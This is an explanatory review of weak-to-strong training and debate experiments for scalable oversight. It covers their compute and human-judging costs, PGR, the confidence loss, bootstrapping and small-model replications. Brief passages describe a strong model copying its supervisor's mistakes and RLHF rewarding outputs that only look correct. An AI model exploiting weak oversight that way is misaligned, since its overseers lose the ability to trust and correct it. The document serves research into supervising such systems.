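# The compute and human labour needed for weak-to-strong and debate experiments, and what small-model versions show

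## What the experiments consist of and where the costs arise

Weak-to-strong and debate experiments both study scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small language model produces the labels used to train a larger one. In a debate experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

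Companies train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably say whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. The feedback would contain errors, and training on it could reward outputs that merely look right.

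Researchers can't measure how well a supervision method works on tasks where nobody can check the answers. Weak-to-strong and debate experiments therefore use a scaled-down version of the problem. The experimenter chooses a task with known answers, a supervisor that does the task badly, and a model that could do it better, then uses the known answers to measure how much the supervision helped.

### Weak-to-strong training

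The procedure starts from pretrained models, which have already learned to predict text from a very large body of it. Each then gets a short further course of training on one task, known as fine-tuning. An experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
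3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the level the larger model reaches when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling despite the supervisor's errors.

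Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is not obvious that PGR should ever be above 0. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should copy the labels perfectly. The hope is that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so even flawed labels can draw out an ability it already has.

PGR is a ratio, so small errors in the student's score matter more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a gap of 20 points, an error of one point moves PGR by 0.05. With a gap of 2 points, the same error moves it by 0.5. PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it has no sensible meaning when the small model scores as well as the large one. The plotting code in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the software that accompanied the paper, leaves such pairs out. According to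 its README, results should be similar to the paper's only "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so using several seeds means repeating every run several times. A trustworthy PGR therefore takes more than three training runs, and it is easier to obtain with access to a large model.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

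*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater looks for the other's weakest point, the judge reads one short line of argument instead of surveying every argument about every destination.

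The debate proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who is limited to quick calculations and checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify. The same judge, listening to two perfect debaters, can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be far larger and includes any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. But the theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for people and language models.

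Most experiments simplify the debate game. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each question has two candidate answers, the experimenter assigns one to each debater, and the debaters argue for three rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The experimenter prompts existing models to act as debaters and judge, without training them. The score is the judge's accuracy.

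That accuracy needs a baseline, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues arranged by running every question twice, once for each answer. Consultancy is meant to imitate a bad case of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback hears only from the model and cannot tell whether its answers are correct.

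Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, though, as they concede, because the adviser is wrong half the time. The judge answering without help is a harder baseline to beat. Suppose a judge is right 72% of the time alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate. Debate then beats consultancy by ten points, but the judge would still do better without either.

The judge-alone baseline is harder to beat on some tasks than on others. In a hidden-passage task, the debaters can see a text and the judge cannot, so the judge alone is often close to guessing and any honest quotation helps. Experimenters can add an upper comparison by showing the judge the whole passage. On a mathematics or science question, the judge sees everything the debaters see, and debate has to make up for the judge's lack of skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester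 and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, so they did not need to recruit a separate group to answer unaided.

### The price of a single run

Engineers reckon the cost of a language model in arithmetic operations. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training needs that forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. Hence two rules of thumb:

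training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Both come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They omit the computation a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and which *CWM* (2025) calculates separately. The omission hardly matters for short texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this computation as minor once the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of the text length, or about 42 for a text of 500 tokens. Models with billions of parameters have widths in the thousands.

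One pass through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each covers 5 million tokens. Fine-tuning a strong student with 4 billion parameters on them takes about 6 × 4 billion × 5 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A single data-centre chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take five minutes.

Of the other two steps, training the strong ceiling takes as much compute as training the student. A weak supervisor with half a billion parameters needs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations to train on the same number of examples and another 5 × 10¹⁵ to label the student's examples. The three steps together take about eleven minutes. These model sizes are realistic, since Anthropic used a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor in its 2026 work on automated alignment researchers.

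Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. The Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further), and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all Qwen3 models were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the training rule gives about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about seven million times the compute of the fine-tuning run, and the processor that finished the student in five minutes would need 68 years. The ratio would be the same for a bigger student, because model size cancels out and leaves only the ratio of 36 trillion tokens to 5 million. Experimenters therefore depend on models that someone else has paid to pretrain.

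A single debate without training takes far less compute than training the student. Two debaters speaking three times each, plus one verdict, make seven model calls. If each call processes 2,000 tokens in a model of 70 billion parameters, the debate takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, a sixtieth of the student's training run. Debating a thousand questions, however, takes sixteen times as much compute as that run. Best-of-N sampling, a lower-compute substitute for training a debater to persuade, has the debater draft N versions of each statement and keeps the one that scores highest. With N at 4 and one extra call per statement to choose among the drafts, the seven calls become 31. Consultancy over three rounds takes six or seven calls, and the experimenter has to run it for both answers.

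### How the runs multiply

One supervisor and one student yield a single PGR, from which nobody can tell whether the result depends on the size of either model. Researchers therefore take a range of models and try every pairing. With k models there are k runs on correct labels, and these serve both as weak supervisors and as strong ceilings. There are also k(k − 1)/2 pairs of a smaller and a larger model, each of which needs a student. The total for one dataset and one seed is

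k + k(k − 1)/2

Eight models need 36 runs, 8 on correct labels and 28 on weaker models' labels, one for each pair. With 22 datasets, the number of language tasks in the paper by Burns and colleagues, and 3 seeds, the total is 2,376. Sharing the correct-label runs between pairs avoids training three models afresh for each pair, which would take 84 runs instead of 36 for each dataset and seed. OpenAI changed its script for this reason. The newer script also trains each model on the labels of another model of its own size, which adds 8 runs each time and brings the total to 2,904. Any new training method needs its own students for every pair, which adds 1,848 runs even if the correct-label runs are reused.

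The number of runs understates the largest model's share of the compute. The largest model trains once as a ceiling and once under every smaller supervisor, while the smallest trains only once. Qwen3 includes six dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A full sweep, with every ceiling and pairing, takes 21 runs. At 5 million tokens a run, that is about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the largest model's six runs account for 62% of them. The sweep would take six and a half hours on the processor above, or eighteen days with 22 datasets and 3 seeds. A 32-billion-parameter model would not normally fit on one chip during full fine-tuning, so the experimenter needs several at once, but a university group can still afford this.

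In debate experiments, the number of model calls multiplies across questions, judges, debaters and ways of conducting the exchange. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made roughly 5 million model calls, or more than 4,000 per question.

### Four scarce inputs

The number of operations therefore seldom prevents an experiment. Four other things can be scarce, and an experimenter may have plenty of one but none of another.

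The experiments need a family of comparable models, meaning models of different sizes trained in the same way on similar data, so that size is the main difference between them. Otherwise, a student may beat its supervisor because it was trained on better data. Qwen3's six dense models come close to this ideal, and their licence lets anyone use them. But they span a factor of only about 53 in size and roughly the same in pretraining compute, whereas the internal OpenAI models that Burns and colleagues used spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the smaller chat models also learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, which makes them an odd choice for a supervisor that is meant to know less than its student. The base versions, which have had only pretraining, are better suited to the role.

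Weak-to-strong experiments change the student model's parameters, and some debate experiments change the debaters'. The companies behind the strongest models rarely let outsiders do this, and access is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Outsiders who need to train a model are therefore left with using open-weight models or working at one of these companies.

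**Model calls.** Running a prompted debate takes access to models and money to run them, but not permission to train them. That access can lapse. One of the judges in the study by Kenton and colleagues was a particular version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. A team repeating the comparison after that date will have to use another judge.

Weak-to-strong experiments between models need no human time beyond the work of making the answer key, which is a large part of their appeal. Debate is designed for human judges, so human time is hard to avoid in debate experiments, though in theory a judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or 23 bits for a million gates. One debater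 writes out the value of every gate, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and the judge never makes mistakes, and it does not cover how long a person takes to check a gate.

An experiment needs many judgments to measure how often people make mistakes. To detect a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy at the usual significance level and power, a study needs about 350 independent judgments per condition. Comparing debate, consultancy and a judge working alone would therefore take over 1,000 judgments, or about 265 hours of reading at 15 minutes each. Irving and colleagues expected human judgments to be scarce and suggested training a model to predict them, so that it could judge most debates instead. Later experimenters have often skipped human judgments and prompted a weaker model to act as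 the judge. Even Carro and colleagues, who did recruit people, analysed only 507 human decisions, compared with more than 75,000 from models.

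## Weak-to-strong training inside OpenAI's GPT-4 family

OpenAI ran the original weak-to-strong experiment on a large family of comparable models, which few others have. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues reported results for base models that share GPT-4's architecture and pretraining data but differ widely in pretraining compute. The smallest weak supervisors had used about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and the largest about a tenth. The largest strong student was GPT-4 itself. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the best-known result is a small model from the GPT-4 family that is about as capable as GPT-2.

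### The three kinds of task

The 22 language datasets cover ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so guessing scores 50%. They trained the supervisor on one half of a dataset and had it label the other half for the student. These labels are probabilities, so the student might learn from "70% likely yes" instead of a plain "yes".

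In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, and the student trained on the supervisor's answers to another 50,000. The test set contained 5,000 more puzzles.

The last task was reward modelling, a step in RLHF. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and OpenAI then trains its assistant to produce replies that score highly. Burns and colleagues used the private comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models and measured how often the student picked the reply that people had preferred. They did not train an assistant with the resulting reward model.

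The language datasets and the chess puzzles were public, and OpenAI already had the ChatGPT comparisons, so nobody had to produce new ground-truth labels.

### What plain fine-tuning recovered

When Burns and colleagues simply fine-tuned each student on its supervisor's labels, the student beat the supervisor in almost every pairing. The share of the gap it recovered depended on the task and on the sizes of both models.

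| Task | Typical PGR | With a larger supervisor | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | Rises substantially | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low | Stays low |

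On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. When the smallest model in the family supervised it, the median recovery was only about 25%.

In chess, by contrast, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap for a given supervisor, and with the weakest supervisors, extra size brought almost no extra accuracy. Some students with much weaker supervisors found the right move less often than the same model did without any fine-tuning. PGR compares a student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can be positive even when training made the model worse.

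The reward-modelling result was the worst of the three and the most relevant to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues took their combined results as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". They softened "will likely" to "may" in the 2024 conference version.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the student already had from pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes some of the gains to knowledge that the supervisor picked up from correct labels and that the student did not fully have beforehand. Because the two know different things, a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%.

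### The confidence loss

To reduce the pressure to copy the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which also rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the target answer. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Training on a batch of examples goes as follows:

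1. The student gives each example a probability of "yes".
2. The training program picks a threshold that exactly half the batch exceeds. Everything above it becomes a firm "yes" (1) and everything else a firm "no" (0).
3. The program blends these firm answers with the supervisor's labels, and the student trains towards the blend.

Suppose the supervisor gives an example a 0.3 probability of "yes" and the student gives it 0.9, which is above the threshold and so is rounded up to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student from 0.9 towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student keeps its answer. α rises from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor's labels. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

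The method adds almost no compute per run, because the forward pass already needed for training also produces the student's answers. On the language tasks, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student trained with the smallest supervisor. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the resulting model performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

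There is also some evidence that the confidence loss works as intended, by making students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Under plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they must have been copying some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly on examples that the supervisor had got wrong.

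But the method also entrenches the student's own mistakes, so it should help only when the student's judgment is better than the supervisor's. As expected, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it sometimes did nothing or lowered accuracy when supervisor and student were close in size. The threshold also relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers. Burns and colleagues say in the summary that the method "still doesn't work" on ChatGPT preference data.

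### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess, results went from good to poor as the gap between supervisor and student grew. Bootstrapping replaces one large gap with several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles to train a somewhat larger model, which then labels new puzzles for the next model up, and so on to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and three rounds of training, each on 50,000 new puzzles.

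Bootstrapping improved PGR, most of all for the larger students. Accuracy levelled off as the student grew under plain fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so shorter steps had little to offer.

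Bootstrapping needs at least one model between the weakest and the strongest, preferably from the same family, so that better pretraining data can't explain the gain. The family also has to span a wide range of pretraining compute. Three equal steps across the whole GPT-4 range would each multiply compute by about 215, while three across the dense Qwen3 models would each multiply it by less than four. Even the direct jump from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest is smaller than one GPT-4 step, so there may be no problem for bootstrapping to fix.

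The intermediate students add two training runs to each chain, but both use smaller models than the final run. The number of puzzles doubles from 100,000 to 200,000, though only the first 50,000 need correct solutions.

### A partial remedy for reward modelling

Neither method worked well for reward modelling, so Burns and colleagues tried generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any of the supervisor's labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies but not the human preferences between them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, interprets this step as focusing the student on the kind of text found in the task.

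The extra step also improved the strong ceiling, so Burns and colleagues measured PGR against a ceiling model that had also been given that step. PGR still rose by 0.1 to 0.2. It reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped each training run at its best point, but they used the correct answers to find that point, and nobody would have those in the real problem.

The plotted results for generative fine-tuning end at students with about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. These results are the strongest evidence of progress on the task closest to RLHF, but no published result shows whether the gain holds for GPT-4 itself.

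### What the smaller models would have shown

Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their design is that it works with "any pair of weak and strong models" and doesn't need expensive state-of-the-art ones. OpenAI released code for others to try it and offered grants for related research. The design does work with any pair in the sense that any two models of unequal ability will produce a figure for performance gap recovered (PGR), but their own results show that a PGR from the wrong pair can be misleading. The 2024 version of the paper no longer lists this advantage in its account of the method.

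The confidence loss is the clearest example of a method that small-model experiments would have undervalued. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with the smaller students, so a team that had only those models could reasonably have dropped it. But it gave the paper's best language result when the student was large and the supervisor was much weaker.

On chess, the same team would have erred in the opposite direction by judging plain fine-tuning a success, since it can recover more than 40% of the performance gap when the supervisor and student are close in size. The team would have seen near-zero recovery, and therefore a reason to try bootstrapping, only with a student much larger than its supervisor.

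Overfitting to the supervisor also depends on the size gap between student and supervisor. When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. With larger gaps, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to PGR. Stopping when the student agreed most with the supervisor's labels on held-back examples, which requires no correct answers, gave only about a third of that gain. A team working with models close in size could easily miss this effect and conclude that training length hardly matters.

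On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the student with five examples labelled by the supervisor instead of fine-tuning it. The results depended on the student's absolute size. Small students did badly, while the largest did at least as well as with plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either prompting or plain fine-tuning.

Smaller models would have been enough to reach some of the conclusions. Reward modelling went badly even across small gaps between the weak and strong models, so a pair that needed little compute would have revealed the problem. Burns and colleagues also saved effort with linear probing, which keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its internal values. The trends were similar to those from full fine-tuning, and the first positive results for the confidence loss and bootstrapping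 came from this quicker set-up. Linear probing was good for finding ideas but less reliable for ranking them, since some simpler confidence losses looked helpful with probes but generally did less well than the final version under full fine-tuning.

A student also needs enough pretraining for weak-to-strong generalization to appear. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed two open models of about 7 billion parameters through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of one and 317 of the other. Models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families supervised them on judging which replies were more helpful or harmless. Early versions of the students failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions did, and the gains then levelled off. The effect therefore does not require a model of GPT-4's scale, but a team that tested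 an under-trained student could wrongly report that it does not exist. Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each student, so the effect may appear at a different point in pretraining under full fine-tuning.

The range of compute an experiment needs to cover depends on its purpose. Burns and colleagues hope to use weak-to-strong methods to align the first models that can automate alignment research, and they assume this might require bridging at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Their model family spans well over four orders of magnitude. The dense Qwen3 models span less than two, so a result from them would have to be extrapolated across a further factor of nearly 200 in compute to reach four.

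### What holding back GPT-4 was worth

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which can produce a method that works only on the test used. They also tried many methods, which adds to that risk. Stronger regularisation, averaging the student's parameters over training and having the student rephrase the questions all failed to bring clear improvements. To protect the final result, they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, keeping GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of development.

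The final GPT-4 runs thus tested whether a method developed on smaller models would carry over to a larger one, and the confidence loss did. This is good evidence for small-model work, and better than a trend line fitted after the fact. But the largest supervisors already had about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, so the step up to the held-out model was only about one order of magnitude, within a single family. A team whose largest model is a thousandth of the size of its target can't rely on this result in the same way.

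The protection was also uneven across tasks. Burns and colleagues report holding out language datasets, but chess and reward modelling were one task each, and they tested bootstrapping fully on chess because the results without it suggested it would help there. Holding out a model also doesn't show how to choose a method when no correct answers exist. Burns and colleagues had correct answers throughout development, even though GPT-4 was not part of it.

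### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their set-up and human supervision of superhuman AI, one of which they call imitation saliency. A future model trained on large amounts of human text will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgments, it may most easily learn to reproduce those judgments, including the errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's errors.

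Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Imitation therefore looks like less of a problem as the experiment is scaled up, but imitation of human supervisors' mistakes may become more of a problem as models get better at predicting people.

Burns and colleagues made the supervisor easy to copy by adding its answer to the text of every question. Average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the method's large advantage mostly disappeared. The test is extreme, since no real supervisor's answer would be printed in the question, but it shows that the headline PGR depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to reproduce.

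A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal activations for science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the activations and the student saw all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was far more accurate than its labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

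Later theory is consistent with this. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) derives a bound that captures the intuition that the student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that other theoretical work has found that the gain correlates with how badly the student fits its supervisor.

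Whether a student outperforms its supervisor also depends on the amount of training data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of a teacher model's outputs. A student larger than its teacher could beat it when data was limited, but with enough data the student's performance fell back to the teacher's level. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that this happens even when the student is much larger than the teacher.

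### Pretraining leakage

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data contains a lot of text by people who can do the test tasks well. One of the test datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that similar questions, with answers, appear in the pretraining data. The student has in effect already seen the performance that the weak labels are supposed to draw out. A superhuman model might have seen no such examples of its most important abilities, because no person could have written any. It might have acquired those abilities in another way, such as reinforcement learning, and they could be harder to bring out.

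Using a bigger student from the same family does not reduce this problem, because every model in the family learned from the same human text. Generative fine-tuning may add leakage too, since people or stronger models wrote some of the ChatGPT replies that the student learns to predict.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to label photographs for newer vision models called DINO. DINO had learned from images without labels, so it could not have seen the right answers during pretraining. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger DINO student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. A smaller DINO student had a PGR of 0.58. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore happen without leaked answers, at least in image recognition. The experiment needed only 40,000 labelled images and a linear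 classifier on top of an existing model.

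## Weak-to-strong training on small open-weight models

Anyone with a few data-centre chips can run weak-to-strong experiments on open-weight models. They can retrain the models, read their internal activations and repeat a run years later on the same downloaded files. But these experiments lack the GPT-4 family's huge range of pretraining compute, its uniform training and the private preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

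OpenAI's released code covers only part of the original work. It reimplements the yes-or-no classification experiments, including the confidence loss, and has a separate program for the AlexNet and DINO test. Burns and colleagues call the code "not well tested" and say its settings differ from the paper's.

The example command in the README is useful for checking that the software runs, but it can't measure performance gap recovered (PGR). It uses GPT-2 Medium to supervise GPT-2 Large, a model about twice its size, with one seed, 1,000 examples and 100 test questions. Results like the paper's need a large size gap and repeated seeds. At 80% accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of four percentage points, which could easily exceed the difference in accuracy between two such similar models.

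Researchers have since used the code on larger models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, with at most 10,000 weak labels per task. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight A100 chips. If each example has 500 tokens, two passes through the labels take about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 35 minutes on the single chip assumed in the earlier estimates. Memory is the tighter limit. Updating every parameter of a 14-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser takes over 200 gigabytes, but the larger version of the A100 holds only 80.

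### EleutherAI's repetition

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments in 2024 with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong student. The team saved memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They chose when to stop training by comparing the student's predictions with weak labels on held-out examples, so they didn't need correct answers for that step.

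EleutherAI also replaced accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. EleutherAI published the values as charts, without an overall average. PGR based on AUC isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's accuracy-based figures.

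So the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models or on full fine-tuning. Attempts to strengthen it mostly failed:

- In strong-to-strong training, the student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learns from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- One altered loss penalised the student for being unsure, and another trained it only on examples where it was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
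- The team trained simple classifiers on the student's internal values, then used them to answer the questions directly, to relabel the training data or to discard the examples where they disagreed most with the supervisor. These methods did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets.

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, also got poor results from relabelling. Their second student got fewer answers right than the first. They attribute this to overconfidence, since training a model on its own labels reinforces its existing predictions.

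The confidence loss was the only modification that showed some promise. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. EleutherAI estimated that Llama 3 8B used roughly a 60,000th of GPT-4's compute, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size. OpenAI's results show little benefit from the confidence loss for model pairs of about that size, so EleutherAI had little reason to expect a stronger result.

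That estimate probably places the student too low because it assumes that smaller models are trained on proportionally less text. Developers often train small open models, such as Qwen3, on far more than that. Still, EleutherAI's only reason to be cautious about dropping the confidence loss was that OpenAI had already published results for much larger students.

EleutherAI also suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This can only be true where the student comes close to its strong ceiling, because elsewhere the ceiling run shows directly that the same model can do better.

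### Mixing weak labels with correct ones

The standard experiment gives the student only weak labels, but a real developer could pay for some good ones. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that developers will more often have some good labels than none, because people could often judge an AI system's action given enough time but couldn't spend that long on every action. He calls for research on how to divide a budget between many poor labels and a few good ones, and on how the answer changes with model size.

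Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ran that experiment with the same two models as EleutherAI's repetition. They set the price of a correct label at an imaginary $1 and the price of a weak label at $0.10. The student trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three datasets:

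| Budget | Accuracy of the best mix | Weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Weak labels are right often enough to improve an untrained student, and a small budget buys ten times as many of them as correct labels. Once the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, spending another dollar on correct labels helps more. With a large enough budget, correct labels alone can complete the training, and weak labels are no longer worth buying.

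The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak supervisor, which would cost more than the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out makes sense if the small model stands in for hurried or inexpert people, but a developer who planned to use a small model as the labeller would have to pay for those labels.

Adding two weakly labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. The confidence loss again did not help, as its results either matched those of ordinary training or were one point lower.

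Mallen and Belrose compared Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to see whether the trade-off changes with scale. The weak labels came from an older OpenAI model and were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8B model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70B model's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only ten. If the pattern holds, stronger students need fewer good labels and benefit much less from large numbers of weak ones.

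The comparison is too uneven to establish that pattern. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples and did not allow early stopping. Mallen and Belrose changed their Llama training to match, but they could not add a new output layer to GPT-4o mini as they had for the Llama models. OpenAI may also have optimised its service, or its post-training may have made MMLU especially easy for GPT-4o mini. Mallen and Belrose call the result weak evidence that mixing labels helps at every scale, with the useful budget shrinking as models grow.

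### The supply of comparable models

The EleutherAI pair has a related problem. Alibaba developed the Qwen supervisor and Meta developed the Llama student, so differences in data and design may account for some of the student's gain. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a study of how well models extract dataset descriptions from research papers, avoids this by comparing models of different sizes from a single family.

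In 2024, researchers using open-weight models had to choose between a family trained consistently across many sizes and a stronger family with fewer comparable sizes. EleutherAI's Pythia models come in many sizes and were trained on the same data, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters, and they were already weak for their time. Llama 3 was much stronger and went up to 405 billion parameters, but only three sizes had broadly comparable training, which gives three weak-strong pairs. A study that included powerful models and kept training comparable across sizes might therefore have been possible only inside a company with its own model family.

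Qwen3 partly removes this obstacle. Its six dense sizes make 15 weak-strong pairs, and larger models generally do better. On the easier part of *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within three attempts rose with each step up in the sizes tested, from 36% for the 0.6B model to 71% for the 32B model.

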